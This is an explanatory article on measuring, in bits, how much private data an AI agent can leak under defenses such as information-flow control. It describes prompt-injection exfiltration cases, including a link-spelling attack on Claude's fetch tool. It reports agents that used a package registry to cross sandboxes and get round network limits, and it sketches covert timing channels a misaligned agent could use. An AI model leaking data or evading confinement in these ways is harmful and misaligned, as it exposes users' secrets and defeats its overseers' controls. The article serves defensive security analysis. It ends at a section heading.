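# Measuring how many bits an AI system can leak under a given defense

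## What does it mean for an AI agent to leak a number of bits?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by calling tools, for example to search a mailbox, open web pages, run commands or send messages. People give agents access to private data because most useful tasks need it. The same agent can usually also reach the outside world, so it can leak that data. Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security built on information theory, measures such leaks in bits. The designer of a defense can then state a limit, such as "no more than 5 bits per conversation", rather than only report that the attacks tried so far have failed.

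### How private data gets out

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three conditions that make the usual leak possible: access to private data, exposure to content a stranger may have written, and a way to send information out. Together they allow a leak because a language model receives the user's request, the email it is reading and the web page it has just opened as one sequence of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts carry the user's authority. It may therefore follow instructions in an email as if the user had given them, which is called prompt injection. Willison's example is an email telling an assistant that its owner wants all password reset messages forwarded to the sender and then deleted from the inbox.

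The running example is an assistant of that kind. It reads its owner's inbox, where a recent message contains a six-digit reset code for one of the owner's accounts. The assistant's settings hold a 128-bit API key, a random string that a program presents to an online service to prove its identity. The assistant can send replies, and the attacker can write to the owner and read any replies that come back.

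An AI agent can leak data through its choice of which links to open, without writing a message. In July 2026, Willison (2026) described a demonstration of this by Ayush Paul against Claude, Anthropic's chat assistant, which keeps memories of its user's past conversations and can open web pages. Anthropic had guarded against hostile pages that tell the model to append private data to a web address and then visit it. Claude's fetching tool would open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site that posed as a login check for AI assistants, offered one link per letter with further links behind each, and asked the model to spell out its user's name by following them. The site's owner could read the name from the order of the requests. The attack also extracted the user's home city and employer. Willison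 reports that Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links in the pages it fetches.

Models have become much harder to attack with prompt injection. In 2026, about 6,000 emailed attempts failed to extract one test assistant's secrets, though Willison cautions that this doesn't guarantee a more sophisticated attacker would fail.

An injected agent acts on someone else's instruction, while a misaligned agent pursues an aim of its own that its operators did not intend. The misaligned agent is itself the sender. It can already see the secret and can choose how to encode it and when to send it. Agents can get around their confinement without outside prompting. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI was running agents through internal evaluations with some safeguards switched off. The agents used a shared package-registry service to communicate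 between sandboxes that were supposed to be separate and to bypass network restrictions.

An agent can also leak information by mistake. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an agent told to deal with unanswered email. One message previews the quarterly sales figures, and another comes from a curious colleague who isn't allowed to see them yet. The agent may include the figures in its reply to the colleague. Microsoft's rule of thumb is that a model's mistake or an injection can cause an agent to do anything it could do at its user's request.

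### Secrets, observations and bits

To measure a leak in bits, we have to describe it in terms of probabilities. The *secret* is the private data the attacker wants, treated as a random value where each possible value has a known probability. The *observation* is everything the attacker sees of the agent's behavior, including messages, web requests, refusals, timing and silence. The *channel* is the rule that gives the probability of each observation for each value of the secret.

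Entropy measures how uncertain the attacker is about the secret. For a secret S that takes the value s with probability p(s), it is

$$H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\,\log_2 p(s).$$

If there are N equally likely values, the formula reduces to log₂ N. A fair coin toss therefore has an entropy of one bit. The reset code has a million equally likely values, so its entropy is log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.9 bits. The API key has 2¹²⁸ possible values and an entropy of 128 bits. Entropy is lower when some values are more likely than others. If the owner is busy in one working hour out of ten, the answer to "are you free at three?" has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because an attacker who always guessed "free" would be right nine times out of ten.

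The number of bits leaked is the fall in the secret's entropy. Suppose a reply contains the first three digits of the six-digit reset code. A thousand codes remain possible, which is 9.97 bits of uncertainty, so the other half, also 9.97 bits, has leaked. In simple cases like this one, each leaked bit halves the number of candidates. Twenty bits are therefore enough to give away the reset code. After a twenty-bit leak, a 128-bit API key still has 2¹⁰⁸ candidates, about 3 × 10³², which is far too many to search.

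The same calculation applies to Paul's links. A choice among 26 links carries at most log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits, and a six-letter name carries at most 28 bits (fewer in practice, because names are not random strings). With ten links per page, one for each digit, leaking the email assistant's reset code would take six requests. With sixteen links per page, leaking the API key would take 32. The restriction on web addresses limited each request to a few bits, so the attacker got the model to send more requests.

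The observation can be poorer still. Suppose the attacker sees only whether the assistant replies to an email, and the reply depends in some way on whether the reset code is even or odd:

| The assistant replies | Chance of a reply, even code | Chance of a reply, odd code | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| to every email | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| only if the code is even | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| more often if the code is even | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.19 bits |

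These figures are averages over what the attacker might see, known as Shannon leakage, and other measures of the same channel can give very different numbers. An average can hide a rare but large leak. An assistant that stays silent only when the code is exactly 000000 leaks about 0.00002 bits on average, but when it does stay silent, the attacker learns the whole code.

### Confinement and noninterference

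The problem is much older than language models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. If the program computes wrong results, the customer has those results as evidence, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

Lampson listed ways it could happen. The program might write to a file that its owner can read, send the owner's process a message, or encode the data in the bill for its services. It might also load the machine more heavily at some moments than at others, so that a second program could detect the pattern from changes in speed. Lampson called this last route a covert channel, because nobody intended it for passing information. Noise slows such a channel but does not close it, since a suitable encoding still gets the data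 through reliably. In the bottom row of the table, for example, one email reveals little to the attacker, but if the assistant decides afresh each time, an attacker who sends 25 emails and counts the replies can tell even from odd with better than 99 percent reliability.

The bill is the closest counterpart to an email assistant's reply, because the program has to be able to send it. Lampson judged that a suitably restricted form of bill could hold the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that eliminating the leak would take much more. In the running example, a leak of tens of bits would expose the reset code but not the API key. Eliminating the leak would require what Lampson called masking, in which the customer determines everything that goes into the channel. For the assistant, this would mean that the owner fixes the wording and sending time of every reply, which would leave the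 assistant little to do. Lampson thought it "quite impractical" to use total isolation, under which the confined program may call on no other program. For a customer willing to accept some leakage, Lampson suggested a less demanding approach, bounding the capacity of the covert channels.

Nine years later Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave the ideal of zero leakage an exact form, noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does with a given set of commands has any effect on what the second group can see. If the commands for creating, changing and deleting a file do not interfere with some user, for instance, and the file did not exist at the start, then the system will go on telling that user that there is no such file, whatever anybody else has done to it. For a secret and a channel, the requirement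 is that every observation o has the same probability whichever value the secret takes:

$$P(o \mid s) = P(o \mid s') \quad \text{for all } o, s, s'.$$

Only the top row of the table meets the requirement. The requirement is attractive because nobody has to estimate how likely each value of the secret is or decide how much leakage is too much.

### Why a useful agent cannot meet it

But agents exist to act on private data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes a calendar assistant that replies to emailed meeting requests from any sender with its user's availability. The user wants this disclosure, but noninterference forbids it. If the assistant reports on forty working hours, and each hour independently has a one-in-ten chance of being busy, it discloses 18.8 bits, nearly as many as the reset code contains. The number of bits alone is therefore not enough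 to tell a harmless reply from an account takeover.

An agent can leak private data without putting it in a message, because its decision to send the message can depend on that data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) discusses a plan that sends an email only if a test on the user's account balance has a particular result. Whether the email arrives reveals that result, regardless of its wording. CaMeL, a defense that tracks how private data influences each tool call, blocks the email. Two possible observations can carry at most log₂ 2, or one bit. Most systems for controlling information flow let at least that much through on every run, because an observer can see whether the program finishes.

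One bit is the ceiling only if the attacker sees nothing else. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, argued that allowing leaks through termination can reveal more than it appears to. An assistant that sent numbered progress notes and stopped at the number matching the reset code would reveal all 19.9 bits, though it might need to send a million notes. Timing can leak information faster. If a reply can leave in any of sixteen distinguishable minutes, or not at all, the attacker has seventeen possible observations, which can reveal up to 4.1 bits per email.

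An owner could reasonably require noninterference only for the reset code and the API key, which no meeting reply ever needs, and not for the calendar. This requirement is easy to meet for a component that never receives those secrets. But an assistant that has read the whole inbox has the code in the same stretch of text as the meeting request, and nobody can show by inspecting a language model that its choice of words does not depend on the code. Dongol describes nearly the same case, in which an injection adds "also include the reset code" to a calendar assistant's task. Dongol compares the agent with a reference version that never obeys untrusted content, and counts as a leak only what that version would not also disclose.

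The other remedy is to allow some leakage and limit it. *Belief in Information Flow* starts from programs that have to release some information in order to work. The standard example is a password checker. When a website rejects a wrong reset code, it leaks about 0.0000014 bits, because the visitor has 999,999 candidates left instead of a million. This is acceptable if the site also limits the number of tries. Once some leakage is acceptable, we need to know how much there is, and an answer takes the form "at most k bits".

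### What a figure has to name

A figure like "5 bits" means very little unless it comes with the secret being leaked, what the attacker can see, and what the attacker controls, because changing any of these may change the number. A usable statement about the email assistant would be that it leaks at most 1 bit about the reset code to an attacker who sees only whether a reply arrives and who controls the text of one incoming email.

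The number of bits leaked depends on which secret we measure and how probable the attacker considers each of its possible values beforehand. A reply that lists free hours can leak 18.8 bits about the calendar and nothing about the reset code. An attacker who already knows the first digit of the code starts with 16.6 bits of uncertainty instead of 19.9, so a leak of the same size leaves that attacker with less uncertainty.

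Whether an agent leaks anything can depend on what the attacker can observe. In one of Dongol's examples, the user approves the exact text of each reply, and a monitor blocks anything else. An injected instruction tries to send private data, which gets through only if it matches the approved text. An attacker who only reads the messages sees one message with the approved text in either case and learns nothing. If the data does match, an attacker who can also time the agent's steps sees the message arrive one step early and learns that the private data is the same as the reply.

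Control covers what the attacker can feed the agent, how often, and how the model is assumed to respond. Dongol deliberately takes a pessimistic view and lets the attacker choose both which content the model treats as an instruction and when the model obeys. The analysis leaves out a model that uses the secret to decide when to obey. A misaligned agent could do this by answering at once if the reset code is even and waiting a minute if it is odd. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as an untrusted component and assumes nothing about its behavior, so the same security argument applies to an injection, an error or a misaligned aim. Some limits hold without any assumptions about the model. If the attacker can distinguish only seventeen outcomes, at most 4.1 bits can leak per email, even if the model sees the secret and chooses the outcome. A limit that relies on the model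 not cooperating with the attacker is not guaranteed to hold in that case.

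## Which measure of leakage should an evaluator use?

An assistant that truthfully answers "are you free at three?" leaks 0.47 bits, 0.15 bits or 1 bit, depending on the measure. If the owner is busy in one working hour out of ten, as before, the Shannon leakage is 0.47 bits. The answer also raises the attacker's chance of guessing correctly from 0.9 to 1, a factor of about 1.11, and the base-2 logarithm of that factor gives 0.15 bits. The 1-bit figure is the most that a yes-or-no reply could leak about any owner's calendar.

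An evaluator stating a limit for a defense should normally use the min-entropy capacity. That limit holds regardless of what the attacker knows beforehand, and for nearly every aim an attacker might have. However, it is a poor guide to harm, because a bit of one secret can matter far more than a bit of another.

### Shannon leakage

The formula for Shannon leakage, also called mutual information, subtracts the average entropy left after the observation:

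$$I(S;O) = H(S) - \sum_o P(o)\,H(S\mid o).$$

Suppose the owner uses one of three banks, and the attacker considers all three equally likely. The attacker emails the assistant and notes whether the reply comes in the morning, afternoon or evening. The table shows two assistants whose reply times depend on the bank. The probabilities come from two channels that *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks* (Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2009) used to compare leakage measures.

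| Owner's bank | Scattered assistant: morning | afternoon | evening | Narrowing assistant: morning | afternoon | evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| South | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| West | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The attacker starts with log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits of uncertainty. After a morning reply from the scattered assistant, the three banks have probabilities 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which leaves 1.252 bits. The other times of day give the same result by symmetry, so this assistant leaks a third of a bit. A morning reply from the narrowing assistant rules out South. The probabilities are then 2/3, 0 and 1/3, which leaves 0.918 bits, so the narrowing assistant leaks two thirds of a bit.

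The narrowing assistant leaks twice as much by this measure. But both assistants raise an attacker's chance of guessing the bank in one try from one in three to two in three.

### Two programs with nearly the same Shannon leakage

In 2009 the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith published a much more extreme pair of examples. Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025) reproduces them and shows the arithmetic. The secret A is 8k bits long, and all its values are equally likely. For the 128-bit API key, k is 16. An *all-or-nothing* program prints A if A is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints 1. A *last-bits* program always prints the last k + 1 bits of A.

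Both programs are deterministic, meaning that the secret fixes the output, and in that case the Shannon leakage is simply the entropy of the output. The all-or-nothing program prints 1 with probability 7/8. It prints each of the 2^(8k−3) multiples of 8 with probability 2^(−8k). Its leakage is therefore

$$\tfrac{7}{8}\log_2\tfrac{8}{7} + 2^{8k-3}\cdot 2^{-8k}\cdot 8k \approx k + 0.169.$$

The last-bits program has 2^(k+1) equally likely outputs, so it leaks k + 1 bits. For the API key, it leaks 17 bits and the other program leaks 16.2, so the last-bits program looks slightly worse.

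An attacker would much prefer the all-or-nothing program. It prints the whole key one time in eight, so the attacker's chance of guessing the key in one try is just above 1/8. The last-bits program leaves 7k − 1 bits completely unknown, so the chance falls to 2^−(7k−1). With k = 16, that is 2^−111, or about 4 × 10⁻³⁴.

An evaluator who allowed 20 bits of Shannon leakage from a 128-bit key would pass both programs. An agent can leak all or nothing if an injection usually has no effect but makes the agent send the whole key when it works. If the injection works in one conversation out of a thousand, the Shannon leakage is only 0.128 bits per conversation.

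A small Shannon leakage does not guarantee a small chance of a correct guess. Fano's inequality gives a lower limit on the chance that the attacker guesses wrong, but the limit is often extremely weak. For a program that prints the last 5 bits of a 32-bit secret, it guarantees an error rate of at least 81 percent, while the true error rate is above 99.999999 percent. Smith also showed that the inequality can't be tightened much in general, because the all-or-nothing program comes close to meeting it. The average number of guesses the attacker needs is no better as a safeguard. For the all-or-nothing program it is enormous, even though the first guess succeeds one time in eight.

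### Min-entropy leakage

Smith's alternative was to define leakage directly by the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. Before the observation, this chance is the probability of the likeliest value, which Smith named the vulnerability of the secret:

$$V(S) = \max_s p(s).$$

After each observation, the attacker guesses whichever value is then most likely. Averaged over the observations, the chance of success is

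$$V(S\mid O) = \sum_o \max_s\, p(s)\,P(o\mid s).$$

Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the ratio:

$$L_\infty = \log_2 \frac{V(S\mid O)}{V(S)}.$$

Min-entropy leakage is the fall in min-entropy, which is −log₂ V(S). Each leaked bit doubles the chance of a correct guess. For both assistants in the bank example, the chance rises from 1/3 to 2/3, so each leaks 1 bit.

When the program is deterministic and all N values of the secret are equally likely, each possible output contributes 1/N to the sum, so the attacker's chance of success is the number of possible outputs divided by N. The all-or-nothing program has 2^(8k−3) + 1 possible outputs, so it leaks about 8k − 3 bits, or 125 bits of the API key. The last-bits program still leaks 17 bits. The agent that reveals the key in one conversation out of a thousand leaks 118 bits by this measure.

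A measure based on a single guess is still informative when attackers get several, as real attackers often do. Smith argued that m guesses succeed with at most m times the probability of one. So if an attacker has a serious chance with any practical number of tries, the chance with one try can't be negligible.

Min-entropy also gives sensible results for predictable secrets, which matters because people do not choose passwords at random. *Measuring Information Leakage using Generalized Gain Functions* (Brennan, 2016) describes a secret with 500.5 bits of Shannon entropy that an attacker guesses correctly half the time. For example, one value could have probability 1/2 while 2⁹⁹⁹ other values share the rest equally. The min-entropy of this secret is 1 bit, which corresponds to the attacker's 1/2 chance of guessing it.

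But min-entropy leakage can also miss a leak completely. In *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues consider a cancer that one person in 125 has, and a test that is positive for 90 percent of people with the cancer and 7 percent of people without it. Suppose an assistant reveals its owner's result. The best guess before the result is "no cancer", and it stays the same even if the result is positive. The chance of guessing right therefore does not change, and the min-entropy leakage is zero. Yet a positive result raises the probability of cancer from 0.8 percent to 9.4 percent, which would be very useful to an insurer. Zero min-entropy leakage for one particular distribution is therefore a much weaker guarantee than noninterference.

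### Gain functions

An insurer is not trying to maximize the number of correct diagnoses, so the chance of a correct guess is the wrong thing to count. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, let the evaluator specify what the attacker is after. A gain function g(w, s) gives the value to the attacker of making the guess w when the secret is really s. The attacker picks the guess with the highest expected gain, before and after the observation:

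$$V_g(S) = \max_w \sum_s p(s)\,g(w,s), \qquad V_g(S\mid O) = \sum_o \max_w \sum_s p(s)\,P(o\mid s)\,g(w,s).$$

The leakage under g, or g-leakage, is again a log ratio, log₂(V_g(S|O) / V_g(S)). Min-entropy leakage is the special case in which a correct guess is worth 1 and a wrong one 0.

The choice of guesses and gains can describe very different attackers. Most of these examples appear in lecture slides from École Polytechnique:

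| What the attacker wants | What counts as a guess | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The whole secret in one try | One value | 1 if right, otherwise 0 |
| The whole secret in three tries | A set of three values | 1 if the secret is in the set, otherwise 0 |
| Part of the secret | A value for the first few digits | 1 if they match, otherwise 0 |
| A value near the secret, such as a location | One value | 1 minus the distance, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 |
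| One decisive fact about the secret | "Yes" or "no" | 1 if right, otherwise 0 |
| The whole secret, where a wrong guess raises an alarm | One value, or no guess | 1 if right, negative if wrong, 0 for no guess |

In the bank example, the two assistants leak different amounts if the attacker gets two guesses. Without seeing a reply, the attacker succeeds with probability 2/3. After a reply from the scattered assistant, the two most likely banks have a combined probability of 5/6, which is 1.25 times as high, so the leakage is log₂ 1.25, or 0.32 bits. After a reply from the narrowing assistant, only two banks remain possible, so the attacker is certain to succeed and the leakage is log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits.

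The number of guesses matters even more in Smith's comparison of the all-or-nothing program with one that always reveals all but the last three bits of the secret. For a 64-bit secret, both programs have a min-entropy leakage of 61 bits. But an attacker who is missing only three bits is certain to find the secret in eight tries, while the all-or-nothing program still gives it away only about one time in eight. If a wrong guess raises an alarm, the all-or-nothing program is more dangerous, because the attacker can tell when the printed value is the real secret and guess only then. An attacker missing three bits would be wrong seven times out of eight, and may prefer not to guess at all.

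For the cancer test, suppose the insurer gains 1 by identifying a person with cancer and only 1/124 by identifying a person without it. Before the result, either guess has an expected gain of 1/125. After it, the insurer guesses according to the result, and the expected gain rises to (0.90 + 0.93)/125. This is 1.83 times the earlier gain, so the leakage is log₂ 1.83, or 0.87 bits, whereas the min-entropy leakage was zero.

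The fact an attacker wants can also be a tiny part of a large secret. Suppose the attacker only wants to know whether the owner is negotiating to sell a company, and considers either answer equally likely. A one-bit reply can settle the question with certainty. If the evaluator had defined the secret as the full text of the inbox and the gain as guessing all of it, the same reply would also leak at most one bit, but the attacker's chance of guessing the whole inbox would still be practically zero.

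### Capacity

To calculate any of these leakages, the evaluator has to assume a probability distribution for the secret, and for g-leakage, also know what the attacker wants. The evaluator usually has neither piece of information for an agent exposed to email from strangers. Capacity removes the need for a distribution by taking the largest leakage over all possible distributions.

Min-entropy capacity has a simple formula, which Braun and colleagues derived in a few lines. Start with the factor by which an observation raises the chance of a correct guess. In the numerator, replace each p(s) with the largest value that p takes. This can only increase the result, and the largest value then cancels:

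$$\frac{\sum_o \max_s p(s)\,P(o\mid s)}{\max_s p(s)} \;\le\; \sum_o \max_s P(o\mid s).$$

If all values of the secret are equally likely, the replacement changes nothing and the two sides are equal. So the maximum is reached, and the min-entropy capacity is

$$C_\infty = \log_2 \sum_o \max_s P(o\mid s).$$

The capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of the largest entry in each column of the channel table. For either assistant in the bank example, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 = 2, so the capacity is 1 bit.

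In a deterministic system, every output that can occur has probability 1 for some value of the secret. Each column therefore contributes exactly 1, and the capacity is log₂ of the number of possible outputs. A randomized system with the same number of possible outputs can't exceed this capacity, because no column can contribute more than 1. An evaluator therefore only has to count the distinguishable outcomes to find the limit. For an assistant with seventeen, it is log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits per email.

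The examples so far compare as follows, in bits:

| Channel | Shannon leakage | Min-entropy leakage | Min-entropy capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered assistant | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Narrowing assistant | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| "Are you free at three?" | 0.47 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Cancer test | 0.02 | 0 | 0.87 |
| All-or-nothing program, 128-bit key | 16.2 | 125 | 125 |
| Last-bits program, 128-bit key | 17 | 17 | 17 |

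### A limit for every attacker

Min-entropy capacity gives an upper bound on leakage for nearly all attackers, even though it is defined by one correct guess at the whole secret. In a 2012 result they later named the Miracle Theorem, Alvim and co-authors proved that a channel's g-leakage never exceeds its min-entropy capacity, for any distribution of the secret and any gain function without negative values.

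The proof repeats the step used for capacity. In the formula for V_g(S|O), replace P(o|s) with the largest probability that any value of the secret gives to o. As long as no gain is negative, this can only increase the sum:

$$\sum_o \max_w \sum_s p(s)\,P(o\mid s)\,g(w,s) \;\le\; \Big(\sum_o \max_{s'} P(o\mid s')\Big)\,\max_w \sum_s p(s)\,g(w,s).$$

The last factor is V_g(S), the expected gain without an observation. Dividing by it and taking the logarithm gives the theorem. Under a defense with a min-entropy capacity of 3 bits, an observation can therefore multiply the attacker's expected gain by at most 8. This holds whether the attacker gets one guess or twenty, and whether they want the whole secret or a single fact about it.

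The exception for negative gains matters in practice because systems often lock an account after a wrong guess. Suppose a right guess gains 1, a wrong guess loses 1, and the attacker may decline to guess. An attacker who has observed nothing about a 64-bit secret does best to decline, for an expected gain of zero. With the all-or-nothing program, the attacker guesses only when the program prints the whole secret, for an expected gain of 1/8. Going from zero to 1/8 is an infinite factor, which no finite capacity can limit. For such attackers, it makes more sense to measure the difference in expected gain.

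The attacker may also want something that is not in the agent's data but is correlated with it. An assistant that reports free hours could reveal that its owner is away every third Thursday, and an attacker might infer a course of medical treatment from this. Alvim and colleagues proved that the channel's capacity also limits leaks of this kind, whatever correlations the attacker knows about or discovers later. This is useful because an evaluator who sets a limit today can't list every inference that calendar data will later support.

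Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, reached the same quantity from a different starting point. They assumed that the attacker wants to guess some U that depends on the secret, possibly with a random element, and that the system's designer has no idea what U is. Maximal leakage is the largest factor by which the observation can raise the chance of guessing U, over every possible U, again as a logarithm:

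$$\mathcal{L}(S \to O) = \sup_U\, \log_2 \frac{V(U\mid O)}{V(U)}.$$

Maximizing over the infinitely many candidates for U gives the same sum of column maxima, with each maximum taken only over values of the secret that can occur. If every value can occur, maximal leakage equals min-entropy capacity.

The proof constructs the U that makes the leak look worst by splitting each likely value of the secret into equally likely pieces. For the question "are you free at three?", it splits "free" into nine pieces with probability 0.1 each, to match the 0.1 for "busy". These pieces could be nine equally likely things the owner does in a free hour. Without a reply, the attacker guesses U correctly one time in ten. A reply of "busy" reveals U, and a reply of "free" leaves nine pieces to choose from, so the chance of a correct guess rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. This doubling is the full 1 bit of capacity,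 although the chance of correctly guessing "busy" or "free" rose only from 0.9 to 1, which is 0.15 bits.

The gain-function theorem covers any payoff the evaluator could specify, and maximal leakage lets the evaluator interpret the figure in terms of guesses. Issa and colleagues also showed that the figure doesn't change if the attacker gets several guesses or decides what to guess only after seeing the output.

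### What Shannon capacity is good for

Shannon capacity, the largest Shannon leakage over all distributions, avoids the problem with Smith's programs. In deterministic systems it equals min-entropy capacity, so it is also about 125 bits for the all-or-nothing program. But the two capacities can differ when the system behaves randomly. Braun and colleagues calculated Shannon capacities of 1/3 and 2/3 of a bit for the assistants in the bank example, although both assistants double the attacker's chance of a correct guess.

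Shannon capacity is never larger than min-entropy capacity, and it can be far smaller. Suppose an assistant replies with probability 0.51 if the reset code is even and 0.49 if it is odd. Its Shannon capacity is about 0.0003 bits and its min-entropy capacity is 0.029 bits, roughly a hundred times as much. Issa and colleagues proved that this ratio has no upper limit, so an evaluator can't multiply a Shannon figure by a fixed safety factor to limit how much the leak helps an attacker guess the secret. A small min-entropy capacity, however, does guarantee a small Shannon leakage.

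The difference arises because Shannon capacity measures how much a sender can get through *reliably* over many uses of the channel. That makes it the right measure for a misaligned agent that wants to copy out a large file without errors, a case where min-entropy capacity can overstate the rate. Shannon capacity is unsuitable for a reset code, because the attacker can try a guess that is only slightly better than chance.

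Local differential privacy, a standard from the statistics of private data, is stricter than min-entropy capacity because it limits how much any single output can favor one value of the secret over another. Min-entropy capacity averages over observations, so it tolerates an output that reveals the whole secret if that output is rare enough. For example, the assistant that stays silent only when the reset code is 000000 has a capacity of 1 bit, but it fails local differential privacy for every finite value of the standard's parameter, epsilon. McIver and Sadeghi (2022) showed that epsilon is a capacity for g-leakage measured at the worst output instead of on average. An ordinary password check also fails for every finite epsilon, because a correct guess reveals the password. Smith objected to an earlier worst-case measure on similar grounds, since it gave a password checker as bad a score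 as a program that prints the password. Such a standard will often be too strict for an agent that has to do useful work.

### Equal bits, unequal harm

Ten bits is a lot to leak about a PIN but very little to leak about an API key. In the table, all values of each secret are equally likely. The last column gives an attacker's best possible chance of guessing the secret after one observation from a channel with a min-entropy capacity of 10 bits.

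| Secret | Size in bits | Chance of a blind guess | Best chance after a 10-bit leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes/no fact | 1 | 1 in 2 | Certain |
| Four-digit PIN | 13.3 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10 |
| Six-digit reset code | 19.9 | 1 in a million | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 128-bit API key | 128 | 3 × 10⁻³⁹ | 3 × 10⁻³⁶ |
| A terabyte of model weights | 8 × 10¹² | Practically zero | Practically zero |

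The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. They contain less information than the size of their file, because they are not random and can be compressed somewhat, but ten bits are still only about a trillionth of the file. An attacker who may enter three PINs instead of one has a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing correctly without a leak. By the theorem on gain functions, a ten-bit leak can multiply that chance by at most 1,024, to about 31 percent.

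The same leak from the same data can be harmless or serious, so comparing a leak with the size of the secret does not settle the question either. Alvim and colleagues take a database with random 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users and a program that reveals one user's password, chosen at random. For an attacker who needs the whole database, the chance of success rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰. For an attacker who needs only one account, no matter whose, it rises from 2⁻¹⁰, about one in a thousand, to certainty. The leakage is 10 bits in both cases. All measures based on ratios have this property, because they depend only on how many times the attacker's prospects have doubled.

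Alvim and colleagues therefore also studied additive leakage, which is the attacker's expected gain after the observation minus the expected gain before it. For the whole database the difference is negligible, and for any one account it is about 0.999. If gains are measured in money, additive leakage is the attacker's expected earnings from the attack, so an evaluator can compare it with the attack's cost. But differences can mislead too. A rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001 and a rise from 0.4 to 0.7 both come to 0.3, although the first is a much greater loss because the account was practically safe before. Alvim and colleagues suggest, as a rough rule, that a leak is significant only if both the ratio and the difference are large.

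The largest additive leakage over all distributions is hard to compute, even for an attacker who only wants to guess the secret, but the capacity gives a quick upper limit. Issa and colleagues proved that a maximal leakage of L bits can raise the chance of guessing anything about the secret by at most 1 − 2^(−L). A defense limited to 0.1 bits can't raise any such chance by more than 7 percentage points, so it gives some protection even to a yes/no fact. At 1 bit the limit is 50 points. At 10 bits it is 99.9 points, and the defense protects only secrets that were very hard to guess before the leak. An evaluator who reports a capacity should therefore also give the attacker's chance of success before and after the leak for each secret the agent holds.

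## How does restricting an agent's outputs cap what it can leak?

An agent that can produce only N distinguishable outputs has a min-entropy capacity of at most log₂ N bits, whatever the model inside it does. A designer can therefore lower the cap on leakage by allowing fewer possible outputs. But most useful agents have to write free text, so current defenses first track who may receive which data (information-flow control). They restrict the form of an output only when something derived from private data has to reach someone who isn't allowed to read that data.

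### Labels and the check before each tool call

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a planner built at Microsoft. A planner is the program that passes messages to the language model and decides whether to run the tool calls the model proposes.

Fides attaches two labels to every piece of data. The confidentiality label lists who may read it, and the integrity label records whether it comes from a trusted source. For the email assistant, only the owner may read the message with the reset code, and anything a stranger wrote is untrusted.

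When the agent combines data, the labels carry over to the result. A summary of two documents may go only to people who can read both, and it is untrusted if either document is. With a language model, nobody can tell which parts of the input shaped a given sentence of the output, so Fides labels the output as if all of them did. Once the model has read the reset code, everything it writes carries the owner-only label, including sentences that don't mention the code.

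Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules. A call with serious consequences, such as a bank transfer, may go ahead only if no untrusted data influenced it. The agent may send a message only if every recipient is allowed to read everything that went into it. The second rule stops the agent from sending people data they aren't allowed to read, even when an injection is steering it.

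An agent completes far fewer tasks under these rules if the model reads everything directly. Costa and colleagues tested the rules on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 injected tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. With GPT-4o as the model, a basic agent completed 98.8 percent of the banking tasks without the rules and 37.5 percent with them. On Slack, the figure fell from 93.3 to 20 percent.

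Fides recovers part of the loss by hiding data from the model. When a tool returns something that would taint the conversation, Fides stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. For example, the model can send three emails to a colleague by putting the variable's name in the message field, without reading the emails. With the checks on, Fides completed 52.5 percent of the banking tasks and 47.6 percent of the Slack tasks. It did worse than the basic agent on travel, where the policies blocked little and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. No injection got past the checks. Without them, 152 succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against Fides.

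### Letting a small answer out

The planner's model sometimes needs information about the hidden data. For example, to decide whether to create a calendar entry, it needs to receive whether the email contains a meeting request. Declassification means deliberately releasing such a fact under a weaker label than the data it came from.

Fides uses a second, quarantined language model that has no tools. The planner gives this model the variable, a question and a required format for the answer. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step constrained decoding rules out every token that would break the format. If the format is Boolean, the answer can only be true or false, whatever the email contains.

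Fides includes an answer's type in its label and ranks types by how much information they can carry, from lowest to highest: Booleans, choices from a fixed list, and free text. A policy can then allow a Boolean where it would block free text. Costa and colleagues note that low-capacity outputs are less useful for delivering an injection or leaking data, but they do not calculate a limit on leakage in bits. Their only figure, 1 bit for a Boolean, describes how much untrusted data can influence the agent. They also left constrained decoding out of the AgentDojo tests because most tasks did not need it, so the results above do not show how well agents work when their outputs are restricted.

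### What the labels miss

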